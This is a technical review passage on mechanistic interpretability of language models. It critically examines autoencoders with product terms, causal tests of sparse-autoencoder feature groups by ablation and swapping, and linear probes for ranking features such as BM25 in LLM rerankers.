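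*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq et al.) instead divides the attention weights into parts that typically span several heads. One part of the query weights is active on certain linking verbs, such as "is". This part and one part of the key weights together detect "it" followed by such a verb. The query part also interacts with a second part of the key weights, which does mostly the same job as the first.

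## Autoencoders that represent products of features

The model itself multiplies features when an attention head matches a query with a key. Researchers have also built products of features into autoencoders, where the products are part of the description of the model. They did this to address the "Starbucks" problem. An additive decoder can represent the company as a separate latent or as "star" plus "coffee", but not as an interaction between "star" and "coffee".

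The problem may extend beyond brand names. If latents simply added, those active on "shovel" would stay active in "yellow shovel", and some for "yellow" would join them. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this with 200 sequences of phrases, each starting with a noun and adding up to five adjectives. Wide enough SAEs behaved as expected in simulations with known features, but in real language models, adding compatible adjectives switched off latents that had been active on the noun. This shows that the latents active on a phrase aren't simply the union of those active on its words. It doesn't show that features multiply, because absorption, for instance, could also switch a latent off.

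### Adding products to the decoder

PolySAE, which Koromilas and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, keeps the ordinary SAE encoder and extends the decoder:

x̂ = c + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

Here z is the list of latent activations, and Az is the usual weighted sum of one direction per latent. The tensor product z ⊗ z contains the product of every pair of latents, and B assigns a direction to each. Γ assigns a direction to each product of three latents. The learned coefficients λ₂ and λ₃ scale the two new terms. If both are zero, PolySAE is an ordinary SAE.

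Written out in full, B would be enormous. With 16,384 latents and the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 small, it would hold about 206 billion numbers. PolySAE therefore never stores it, and computes the terms as follows:

1. Multiply z by a matrix U, which gives a list h of 768 numbers. Each entry of h is a weighted sum of the latents.
2. Multiply h by a matrix to get the linear term.
3. Square each of the first 64 entries of h, and multiply the results by a second matrix to get the pair term.
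4. Cube the same 64 entries, and multiply by a third matrix to get the triple term.

Squaring a weighted sum produces products of its terms, so step 3 covers every pair of latents without listing them. The extra matrices have about 688,000 entries, or 2.7% of the size of the ordinary SAE. But all 134 million pairs share 64 squared sums, so training can't set the direction for one pair independently of the others.

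The columns of U must also have length 1 and be at right angles to one another, which prevents them from duplicating each other. Training restores this property after every step. In a test on GPT-2 small, the constraint raised the average probing score from 75.0 to 77.9 without adding parameters.

A small example shows how a new direction can appear. Let s and c be the activations of a "star" and a "coffee" latent, and let U produce two sums:

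h₁ = (s + c)/√2 and h₂ = (s − c)/√2

Suppose the decoder adds half of h₁² − h₂² along a "brand" direction, at right angles to the directions of both latents:

| Active latents | h₁² | h₂² | Amount of "brand" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" only | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| "Coffee" only | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The amount of "brand" is exactly s × c. An ordinary decoder with the same two latents could only produce outputs in the plane of their two directions. This example works because the s² and c² terms cancel. In general they don't, so a latent that fires alone can also contribute a term that grows with the square of its activation.

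### What the comparison with ordinary SAEs measures

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAEs with ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model they used three ways of enforcing sparsity, each with 16,384 latents and a target of 64 active ones. The probing test covered six classification tasks, such as identifying a text's topic or programming language. For each class, a classifier used only the latent whose average activation differed most between texts inside and outside the class.

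PolySAE had a higher average F1 score than the ordinary SAE in all 12 comparisons. The gains ranged from 0.7 to 12.3 percentage points, with a mean of about 8. The classifier uses only the latents, not their products, so the gain shows that training with the new decoder leads the encoder to latents that each match a class better. It doesn't directly measure interactions. With five latents instead of one, the mean gain fell to about 5.5 points, and the ordinary SAE was ahead by 7 points in one of the Gemma comparisons.

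PolySAE's reconstruction error was close to that of ordinary SAEs. It was slightly higher in seven comparisons, lower in three and the same in two. This is a little surprising, since the extra terms could not increase the error if training found the best values for them. If products made up a large part of what ordinary SAEs miss, one would expect the error to fall.

To check whether the pair terms merely reflect which latents fire together, Koromilas and colleagues calculated the strength of each pair's term from the trained decoder for GPT-2 small. They then counted how often the two latents fired on the same token in a million texts. The correlation between strength and co-occurrence was 0.06. In an ordinary SAE, the correlation between the covariance of each pair of latents and their co-occurrence was 0.82.

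The comparison is uneven because covariance is largely an average of the product of two activations, which is zero unless both latents fire, so it almost inevitably tracks co-occurrence. The PolySAE strengths depend only on trained weights, so it would be fairer to compare them with the similarity of decoder directions in the ordinary SAE. The correlation of 0.06 is evidence against the explanation that the pair terms only record how often latents fire together, but random weights would also give a correlation near zero. Because pairs share the same 64 sums, a strong term for two latents that rarely fire together may be a side effect of fitting other pairs.

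The individual examples are more suggestive. In one strong pair, a latent for "star" and a latent for "coffee" or "tea" both fire on "Starbucks". Another pair combines "genetic" with "mod" in "genetically-modified". Koromilas and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate 70,000 pairs on how well their contexts matched a concept composed of the two latents, and 12% of the pairs scored above 0.9. There are no ratings for random pairs or for pairs from an ordinary SAE, so it's hard to know how much of that 12% is due to the product terms.

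### A steering test without the product

Koromilas and colleagues also tried to steer GPT-2 small towards 27 composed concepts. For each concept, they wrote 12 neutral prompts where it could plausibly come up, such as one about a controversial cross-border pipeline. They added the decoder directions of the two relevant latents to the residual stream at every token and recorded the rank of the target word among the model's predictions.

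The two controls were no steering and the same procedure with an ordinary SAE. PolySAE directions improved the target's rank over no steering in 230 of 324 cases and worsened it in 3. When results were averaged by concept, PolySAE directions beat the ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts. With "Canada" and "oil", for example, PolySAE steering produced "Keystone XL", while the ordinary SAE's directions produced "Trans Mountain pipeline".

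However, the steering test added only d₁ + d₂, the sum of the two latents' own directions, and not the direction that the decoder assigns to their product. The test supports the claim that PolySAE's latents are better to combine for steering, but it can't show that their product matters. Showing that would require injecting the product direction as well, and comparing the pair with each latent alone and with mismatched pairs. The concepts may also favour PolySAE, since they came from its own list of interactions.

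### Products of the input's dimensions

PolySAE first finds latents and then multiplies them. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, put the multiplication into the encoder. Each latent is the product of two weighted sums of the activation's entries:

z = (l · x)(r · x)

The autoencoder reconstructs x ⊗ x, the table of all products of two entries of the activation x, rather than x itself. For a 1,024-dimensional activation, this table has about a million entries, but calculating the training error doesn't require building it. The approach resembles a bilinear MLP, except that the products are in the autoencoder rather than the model under study.

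Such latents suit features that need several dimensions. Suppose a feature lies on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The sum x₁² + x₂² equals 1 on that circle, so a combination of two squared terms can represent the whole feature. An ordinary SAE needs several latents to cover it. However, x and −x have the same table of products, so the autoencoder can't tell an activation from its opposite. We can also read a bilinear latent as "star" times "coffee" only if its two weighted sums happen to pick out those features.

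Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidate groups of latents in Qwen3-0.6B and found some curved or clustered structure in roughly half, including an off-centre circle for the first digits of years. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), a later study of Qwen 3.5, compared latents made of a single squared sum with latents that could mix several. Mixtures reconstructed the activations better, and unrestricted mixtures did best. Each version includes the previous one as a special case, so some improvement was to be expected.

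Their stability test compared autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty. Individual latents agreed by 15–50%, while the spaces spanned by all the latents together agreed by over 90% at similar sparsity levels. The activations seem to determine which space of products an autoencoder keeps much better than how it divides that space into latents. Both studies leave causal tests to later work.

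### Training identity and integration together

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) makes the stronger claim about the model that its activations encode both which features are present (identity) and how they combine (integration). For example, "surprise" should give joy when combined with "birthday" and give anxiety when combined with "diagnosis."

Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, together with two additional parts that also take the latents as input. One is linear. The other is based on a factorisation machine, which gives each latent i a short vector v_i and computes

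½[(Σ v_i z_i)² − Σ (v_i z_i)²]

with the squares taken entry by entry. Subtracting the second sum removes the squares of individual latents, which PolySAE keeps, and leaves only products of different latents. The joint model reduced reconstruction error from 0.275 to 0.162, or by about 41%.

Most of this gain comes from the linear part rather than from products. The linear part is another weighted sum of latents, the same kind of sum that an ordinary decoder computes. In an earlier version, which trained the SAE before the other parts, the linear part accounted for 95.5% of the correction. For the joint model, Claflin replaced the real activation with the reconstruction and measured how much each part reduced the distortion of the language model's predictions. The linear part alone reduced it by 50.9%, the nonlinear part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%, so adding products to the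 linear part gained one percentage point.

Claflin also found two groups of latents, one with small decoder weights and one with larger ones. The group with small weights contributed relatively more to the integration parts, which Claflin interprets as natural specialisation. But each contribution is a share of the latent's total weight, so a latent with a small decoder weight will tend to have a larger share in the integration parts whatever its role.

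To test for a causal effect, Claflin trained a second SAE on the nonlinear part and selected a latent sensitive to both formality and emotion. Claflin then fixed this latent at several values and measured the scores of four groups of words, such as formal and emotional ("devastated") or casual and neutral ("whatever"). The effect on the four groups was not additive (p = 0.027). Changing the linear part or a latent insensitive to the two properties had no such effect.

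This intervention doesn't measure the interaction between two features. Suppose the selected latent promotes formal, emotional words and doesn't affect the other three groups. The statistical test would show an interaction between formality and emotion, even though the researcher changed only one latent. Measuring the interaction would require switching each feature on and off separately.

### Whether a larger dictionary would do as well

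An ordinary SAE with more latents could instead have one for "Starbucks" alongside "star" and "coffee". Koromilas and colleagues accept that such a dictionary could reconstruct activations well, but they object that nothing in it would connect the three latents.

The connection may be recoverable afterwards. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) trains a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" describes each latent as a sum of about four out of 2,304 parts, so a "blue square" latent might break down into "blue" and "square". The parts were interpretable. But the meta-SAE still combines them by addition, and any piece of the "Starbucks" direction that isn't in the sum remains an error.

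Neither Koromilas and colleagues nor Claflin directly tested whether an ordinary SAE with a dictionary several times larger would learn the combinations. The main PolySAE comparisons use equally wide dictionaries, and the additional ones cover widths from about 2,000 to 16,000. PolySAE's extra parameters are a minor concern because they would add only about 450 latents to an ordinary SAE. Claflin acknowledges that much larger SAEs might learn some of the combinations, but the closest control in that study was a second SAE trained on the first one's errors, rather than one large SAE trained from the start.

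### Structure in the activations and steps in the computation

Products of features could reconstruct activations better than every ordinary dictionary even if the model produced those activations without multiplying anything. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model, which are the ones the model's own computations use. Its example is a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. An SAE with four latents will learn one for each combination, because then only one latent is active at a time. Later layers may still read colour and shape separately. The post argues that designing the autoencoder to favour separate colour and shape latents would be cheating, because a researcher can't tell from the activations alone that the model uses this structure.

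A product term can even improve the reconstruction of activations that are exactly additive. In the toy example of superposition, three features lie at 120 degrees to each other. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activation is w₁ + w₂, but interference lowers both readings, z₁ and z₂, to ½. An additive decoder therefore returns ½(w₁ + w₂), and adding the term 2z₁z₂(w₁ + w₂) supplies the missing half. When only one feature is present, the term is zero. The product term improves the reconstruction by correcting the encoder's error, although the features do not interact in the model.

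Where two features do interact, the model need not multiply them. Three different operations agree when each feature is either absent or present at strength 1:

| Strengths of the two features | Product | ReLU(sum − 1) | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ and ½ | ¼ | 0 | ½ |
| 2 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A polynomial decoder could fit any of them approximately. The model may also have no such step, and may instead recognise the tokens of "Starbucks" directly and look up a vector that happens to contain some "star", some "coffee" and something specific to the company.

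Ma and colleagues point out that work such as PolySAE describes representation and reconstruction, but not how the latents' effects combine in later layers. Settling the "Starbucks" case would take two kinds of intervention. Removing "star" or "coffee" from an earlier layer would test whether the model builds the "brand" direction from them, and removing the "brand" direction would test whether later layers use it.

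## Testing feature groups by removing, amplifying and swapping them

Researchers can test a proposed feature group by predicting how changing it will affect the model's output. If a group of latents represents China, removing it should disrupt answers about China, and activating a group for Nigeria in its place should produce answers about Nigeria. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions on the language model Gemma 2 2B, using groups found by co-activation.

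### Finding groups that span several layers

The co-activation methods described earlier group latents within one layer, using a large collection of text. Deng and colleagues instead link latents across layers, using one short prompt at a time. A typical prompt gives three examples, such as "The capital city of Peru is Lima", and ends with "The capital city of China is". The procedure is:

1. Run the prompt and encode the residual stream at every layer with an SAE of 16,384 latents. Keep each latent that is among the five most active on at least one token.
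2. Link two latents in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Drop latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large text collection, and any latents left without links.
4. Treat each set of latents that is still connected as a group.
5. Set all the latents in a group to zero and measure how far the next-token probabilities move, using KL divergence.

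With so few tokens, a high correlation is easy to reach. Two latents that both fire only on "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, even if they respond to different things in other texts. A link also doesn't show that the earlier latent causes the later one, because SAEs in successive layers can detect the same feature. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) follows such chains in GPT-2 Large. A latent for positive evaluations has a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17, while a latent for speech splits into one for what someone said and one for who said it.

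In an earlier version of the study, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), each prompt about a country produced around 70 groups, two or three of which had a large effect. Deng and colleagues first tried to identify the influential groups from automatically written descriptions of the latents. But none of the groups from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some of the descriptions for "beautiful" were about Scotland.

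For country facts, they therefore identified each group by removing it and seeing what the model answered. When they removed one group from the prompt about China's capital, the most likely answer changed from "Beijing" (97%) to "Madrid" (39%), followed by other European capitals, so they took it to be the China group. When they removed another, the most likely next words were "the" (12%) and "China" (7%), so they took it to be the "capital" group. They call China a concept and "capital of" a relation.

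The groups were fairly stable. Prompts about China's capital and its currency gave identical China groups. For country facts, the final China group contains only the latents that appeared for all three relations, and the final "capital" group contains only those that appeared for all ten countries.

### From Beijing to Abuja to English

To swap one concept for another, Deng and colleagues set the first group's latents to zero and raised each latent in the second group by a fixed proportion of its highest activation on the original prompts. They worded the test prompts differently from the original ones, using questions such as "What is the capital city of China?"

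Replacing the China group with the Nigeria group made "Abuja" the most likely answer, at 87%. Keeping the China group but replacing the "capital" group with the "language" group gave "Mandarin" (35%) and "Chinese" (28%). Replacing both groups at once, which Deng and colleagues call composite steering, gave "English" (75%), Nigeria's official language.

"English" is a fairly easy target because it already had a probability of 20% when only the relation changed. Nigeria's currency is a harder target, and after that joint swap the most likely next token was "Nigeria" (43%), ahead of "Naira" (30%).

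Deng and colleagues ran such swaps on three tasks: the capital, currency and language of 10 countries; the translation of 11 English words into Spanish, French and German; and five transformations of 8 English verbs. A swap succeeded if the first few tokens of the answer contained a correct answer for the new concept or relation. The last column below is a rough calculation added for comparison with the joint rate. It multiplies the two single rates and is not their result.

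| Task | Concept swapped | Relation swapped | Both swapped | Product of single rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Word translation | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Verb transformation | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

If the two swaps succeeded or failed independently, the joint success rate should be close to the product of the single rates. It is for country facts, but this isn't a strict test of independence, because the joint swaps used different strengths from most of the single ones and some cases are easier than others. If half of all cases always succeed and the other half always fail, the single and joint rates are all 0.5, although the product is 0.25. Averaging also hides large differences between the joint rate and the product. When the target was a verb's first letter, the joint rate was 0.79, whereas the product of the single rates (0.57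 and 0.81) is 0.46.

The verb results are poor mainly because most relation groups don't work. Swapping the relation never produced a synonym, an antonym or a past tense. About three quarters of the failed relation swaps gave nonsense, such as one repeated token, so the intervention often damaged the model instead of redirecting it. Some verb groups also seem to represent something other than the verb. When the target was the past tense of "sink", the model answered "sought" or "slid", which suggests the group represents words beginning with S.

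Failures in translation were usually closer to the target. When Deng and colleagues replaced "fish" with another word, the model often gave the word for "sea", "river" or "boat". They suspect that other features related to water were still active.

### A joint swap can succeed by addition

The joint swaps show that researchers can combine the groups, but not that the groups interact inside the model. Suppose that, once the China and "capital" groups are gone, all the candidate answers have a score of 0. Amplifying "Nigeria" adds 3 to every fact about Nigeria, and amplifying "language" adds 3 to every language:

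| Answer | Added by "Nigeria" | Added by "language" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuja | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| English | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Mandarin | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The effects of the two groups may simply add, and their sum may be enough to make "English" the top prediction. Alternatively, the model could use the "language" group to look up a fact about Nigeria, in which case the two groups together would raise "English" much more than the sum of their separate effects. The success rate would be high either way. Deng and colleagues describe the country and translation groups as promoting words related to a country or words of a certain kind, which fits the additive account, as does the high probability of "Nigeria" when the target was "Naira". We could tell which account is right by comparing the joint effect on the logit of "English" with the sum of the separate effects.

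In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for single latents. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For each concept, they found the most correlated SAE latent in Pythia-70M and in Gemma-2-2B. They then steered two latents separately and together, and used a probe on the final layer to measure the change in a concept's log odds. The sum of the separate changes predicted the joint change with an R² of at least 0.98 for every SAE they reported.

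Yet steering one of these latents typically also shifted concepts it was not supposed to affect. Averaged over latents, the effect on the intended concept was only 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined effect on unrelated concepts, depending on the model and the SAE. The effects of two latents can therefore add perfectly even if each latent changes several concepts, so additivity and specificity need separate tests.

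### Layers, single latents and unrelated tasks

The concept and relation groups tend to occupy different layers. Eight of the ten country groups start in the first layer, and so do all the groups for words and verbs. Some, such as the China group, extend through nearly all 26 layers, while the Nigeria group lies mostly in the early and middle ones. The relation groups for country facts and translation appear only in the last quarter to half of the model.

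Deng and colleagues interpret this as concrete entities appearing early and abstract relations later. That is plausible, but the China group may start early because the word "China" is in the prompt and first-layer latents can respond to it directly. The order of the layers also doesn't establish that relation groups take their input from concept groups. A researcher could test that by removing the China group from the early layers and checking whether the "capital" latents, or later latents for Beijing, change.

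Swapping whole groups worked somewhat better than swapping single latents. For each group, Deng and colleagues found the one latent whose removal changed the output most, and repeated the country swaps with those latents alone. This succeeded in 83% of concept swaps, 83% of relation swaps and 75% of joint swaps, compared with 96%, 93% and 90% for whole groups. This suggests that a concept is spread over several latents. But changing a whole group is also a larger intervention, and Deng and colleagues did not test random groups of the same size to see how much that matters.

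To see whether the groups are specific, Deng and colleagues removed them and tested the model on other questions. Removing the groups for a country fact left accuracy at 100% on other country facts and on verbs, but lowered it to 93% on translation. Removing translation groups lowered accuracy on other translations to 83% and didn't lower it on the other two tasks. Removing verb groups lowered accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks. These tests cover only removal. Amplification is more likely to cause side effects because it adds content that the prompt doesn't call for.

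The country results held up in the larger Gemma 2 9B, with rates of 93%, 97% and 92%. Transcoders gave much weaker results, with relation swaps for translation succeeding only 27% of the time. For some prompts, Deng and colleagues could remove nearly all of the most active latents without changing the answer. They suspect that the transcoders' error terms carried the relevant information.

### How the design may have affected the results

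Deng and colleagues chose the groups partly by their effects. If a researcher searches 70 groups for one whose removal makes the model name other capitals, it is less impressive that the chosen group affects capitals. Wording the test questions differently from those used to choose the groups helps, but both sets covered the same countries and relations.

Latents can be selected by their effect on the output, as long as that effect is then tested on separate prompts to avoid circularity. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared several ways of selecting latents, using about 7,000 prompts for selection and about 1,800 others for evaluation. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the latent that a correlation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one it ranked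 23rd raised that probability from 35% to 40%. Across their tasks, latents selected by a gradient estimate of their effect also had larger effects on the held-out prompts than latents selected by correlation. Held-out prompts should vary in wording, because steering effects can differ between prompts and sometimes reverse, according to earlier work cited in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026).

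Deng and colleagues also chose the steering strengths that gave the best reported success rates. They tried 20 strengths for each kind of single swap and nine combinations for the joint swap. This probably biases the results only modestly, because they chose just a few strengths per task and averaged over many swaps. But the results depend heavily on the strength. Concept swaps for country facts succeeded 96% of the time at a strength of 0.10, 54% at 0.20 and 17% at 0.30. They could get a fair estimate by choosing the strength on some countries and reporting the success rate for others.

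A third problem comes from the SAEs. Whenever Deng and colleagues changed a group, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The accuracy of 100% on some tasks after removal shows that the reconstruction alone doesn't ruin the answers. But the part that the SAE misses may contain information about China, and losing it would make China easier to override. Mueller and colleagues avoid this by adding the original error back:

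new activation = decode(changed latents) + [old activation − decode(original latents)]

The intervention then changes only what the researcher intended. But the error may still contain the old concept, so a swap may succeed less often, as in the transcoder test.

### When the right answer comes from the wrong mechanism

In the Nigeria swap, the prompt still contains the word "China" while the Nigeria latents are artificially active, a combination that ordinary text may never produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions move activations away from their natural distribution, and that SAE reconstruction alone does too. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0,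 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc although both original points are in it.

Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text, and that pathway may happen to produce the expected answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt and switched on only when an intervention pushed the model out of its usual range. Liu and Chen could then turn them off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

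On a task about gendered pronouns, the distance to the nearest natural activation was worse than chance at identifying interventions that use a hidden pathway in all four models, even though such interventions might be expected to move the activation unusually far from natural ones. Liu and Chen had more success when they limited each neuron in the later layers to its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This test worked well if the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable if only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

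In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of one method's successes did, but Liu and Chen had deliberately barred that method from the directions the model normally uses. They did not test amplified SAE groups, so these rates don't apply to the country swaps. The same check would be easy to run there, because ordinary questions about Nigeria show what the later layers normally do when the answer is "Abuja".

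### Random groups as a control

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) used the random controls that the country swaps lack. It studied three latents in Qwen3-1.7B with nearly unrelated directions, labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder". Pushing the activation against any one direction left tasks such as writing a soup recipe intact. Pushing against all three at the same setting produced some recipes that kept their layout but had meaningless codes in place of content. This resembles the redundancy in the OR pattern.

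A simpler explanation is that three changes at once are a bigger disturbance than one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested this by comparing how often the codes appeared under several interventions of similar size:

| Intervention | Outputs with meaningless codes |
|---|---|
| The three latents together | 7 of 72 |
| "Philosophy of mind" alone, at double strength | 1 of 90 |
| Five other sets of three active latents | 0 of 360 |
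| Random directions | 6 of 2,400 |

The codes are therefore specific to this set of three, although seven cases are not many. The other sets also caused damage, with between 8% and 54% of their outputs degenerate by a standard check, compared with 4% for the original three. The controls therefore support the claim that the original three cause a different kind of damage, but not that they cause more of it. A similar experiment on Gemma-2-2B-it also found that changing latents jointly did more damage than a random change of the same size, but the effect there was clearest when the latents were amplified.

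Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that the usual checks for broken text, which look for very short outputs and immediate repetition, are too lenient. In some conditions the checks flagged nothing, even though the variety of words had fallen to about a third of normal.

### A protocol for testing a proposed group

These controls can be combined into one procedure. For the groups "Nigeria" and "language", it would be:

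1. **Fix the choices in advance.** Select the groups and their strengths using some countries and question wordings. Then test the "language" group on other countries, and both groups on new wordings.
2. **Change only the group.** Add the SAE's error back at every layer. If that isn't possible, compare the results with a run that uses the reconstruction but leaves all latents unchanged.
3. **Compare with matched groups.** Draw random groups with the same number of latents in the same layers, similar firing rates and the same total change to the activation. If the real group was the best of 70, select the best of 70 random ones as well. Random latents will rarely produce "Abuja", so also try latents that fire on "Nigeria" but belong to other groups.
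4. **Remove groups singly and jointly.** On ordinary questions about Nigeria's language, record the logit of "English" relative to other candidate answers with both groups intact, with each removed, and with both removed. Apply the interaction formula to these four values. Do the same for amplification, and repeat the removals for individual latents within a group. A small effect is inconclusive, because later attention heads may compensate.
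5. **Test unrelated tasks at the same strength.** Measure accuracy, the variety of words and how often the text breaks down, for amplification as well as removal.
6. **Check the later layers.** Compare their activity with that on ordinary questions that have the same answer, and see whether the result survives when the neurons must stay within their normal range.

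## Probing language models that rank documents for feature combinations

Rerankers are a convenient place to look for feature combinations because search engineers spent decades writing ranking formulas by hand. Both the features and the way they combine are explicit in these formulas, so a researcher can pick a feature or a combination from one and check whether a reranker's activations contain it.

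### How BM25 scores a document

Term frequency (TF) is the number of times a query word occurs in a document. Inverse document frequency (IDF) measures how rare the word is in the whole collection. If n out of N documents contain it, then

IDF = ln[(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)]

The traditional TF-IDF score multiplies the two. BM25 does too, but it limits the effect of repetition and corrects for document length:

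BM25 = Σ IDF × TF / [TF + k(1 − b + b × length / average length)]

The sum runs over the query words. The constants k and b are usually between 1.2 and 2 and between 0.5 and 0.8.

Suppose that out of a million documents, 1,000 contain "penguin" and 100,000 contain "food". The IDFs are 6.91 and 2.20. For the query "penguin food", with k = 1.5 and documents of average length, the scores are:

| Query words in the document | From "penguin" | From "food" | BM25 |
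|---|---|---|---|
| Each word once | 0.40 × 6.91 = 2.76 | 0.40 × 2.20 = 0.88 | 3.64 |
| "Penguin" twice | 0.57 × 6.91 = 3.95 | 0 | 3.95 |
| "Food" six times | 0 | 0.80 × 2.20 = 1.76 | 1.76 |

In BM25, the second occurrence of a query word such as "penguin" in a document adds less than half as much to the score as the first. The formula multiplies a word's frequency by its rarity, so the two interact, but it only adds the contributions of different query words.

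*Latent Terms* (2026) applies the formula to SAE latents from bi-encoders, using each latent's activation in place of term frequency. The multiplication happens in the formula, outside the model, so good search results wouldn't show that the bi-encoder itself combines frequency with rarity.

### Nineteen ranking features in four rerankers

Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan (2025), in *Probing Ranking LLMs*, looked for ranking features in four language models fine-tuned as rerankers: RankLlama2-7b, RankLlama2-13b, RankLlama3-8b and RankPythia-6.9b. All four learned to rank through LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Each model processes one query and one document at a time, and its score is a weighted sum of the final token's activation in the last layer. On a standard test from 2019, the four models scored between 74 and 76 on NDCG@10, compared with 51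 for BM25. NDCG rewards placing relevant documents near the top, and its maximum on this scale is 100.

The procedure was:

1. Take 500 queries from MS MARCO, a large set of web searches, and the 100 documents that BM25 ranks highest for each.
2. Run each query-document pair through the model and record the residual stream after every MLP layer. Average it over all tokens, which gives one vector of 4,096 or 5,120 numbers per layer.
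3. Calculate 19 ranking features for each pair. They come from a list of 136 that Microsoft published with a dataset for training ranking systems. Many of the others need links or web addresses, which these documents lack.
4. For each feature, select more than 5,000 pairs that cover its range of values evenly.
5. For each feature and layer, train a linear probe on 60% of the pairs, with a penalty (lasso) that sets many of its weights to zero. Keep the rest for validation and testing.

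The score for each probe is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

Four features reached an R² above 0.85 in at least one layer of RankLlama2-7b. Two measure coverage, as the number and the share of query words that occur in the document. The others are the mean of TF divided by document length and the variance of TF-IDF, both over the query words. All four became easier to decode towards the last layer. The two coverage features scored between about 0.95 and 0.98 in every model.

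Probes for ten features, including document length and the sum and maximum of TF-IDF, scored below 0.1 in the last layer of RankLlama2-7b. Chowdhury and colleagues found no discernible representation of BM25 either. Probes for query-document similarity, as measured by the older language models BERT and T5, did moderately well, reaching 0.7 in RankLlama2-7b and 0.82 in RankLlama2-13b.

### What the failed probes show

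Many of the failed probes had a strongly negative R², which means that they did worse than always predicting the average. Chowdhury and colleagues misinterpret this as a negative correlation between the feature and the activations. If the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and a probe predicts 4, 5 and 6, R² is −12.5, even though the predictions and the true values are perfectly correlated. A feature with a perfect negative correlation with some activation would get an R² of 1, because the probe could give that activation a negative weight.

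Overfitting is one likely cause of negative values. With 5,000 pairs, a probe has 3,000 training examples for at least 4,096 weights, so it depends heavily on the regularization penalty. Unless the researcher rescales the features first, the same penalty is also weaker for a feature with values in the hundreds than for one with values in the hundredths.

Probes could decode the mean of length-normalised TF, but the R² for its sum was close to zero in all four models. The sum is the mean multiplied by the number of query words, so for queries of equal length, multiplying a successful probe's weights by that number would give an equally successful probe for the sum. Mixed query lengths make the sum harder to predict, but an R² near zero is still surprising and might be due to problems in fitting the probes.

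The BM25 probe's labels are a problem because Chowdhury and colleagues calculated IDF separately for each query, from the 100 documents retrieved for it. If 95 of those contain "penguin" and 40 contain "food", the formula gives "penguin" an IDF of −2.85 and "food" one of 0.40, although "penguin" has the higher IDF in the full collection. Some versions of BM25 replace negative values, but the reranker still has no access to these counts because it processes one document at a time. The failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the models don't compute ordinary BM25, and other researchers have traced a BM25-like computation in a smaller cross-encoder. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) reports that three language-model rerankers ordered documents differently from BM25, but a model can use frequency and rarity without reproducing BM25's ranking.

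The variance of TF-IDF depends on the same unusual IDFs, yet probes decoded it well. Training on other documents for the same query may have helped, because Chowdhury and colleagues don't report keeping each query's documents on one side of the split. Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) kept them together in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* so that their probes couldn't rely on information learned about a particular query.

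Averaging activations over tokens also affects the results. If a direction has strength 1 on every token that matches a query word and 0 elsewhere, its average is the number of matches divided by the number of tokens. This is a length-normalised frequency, even if the model never divides by length. In the last layer, only the final token's activation affects the score, so the average comes almost entirely from irrelevant positions.

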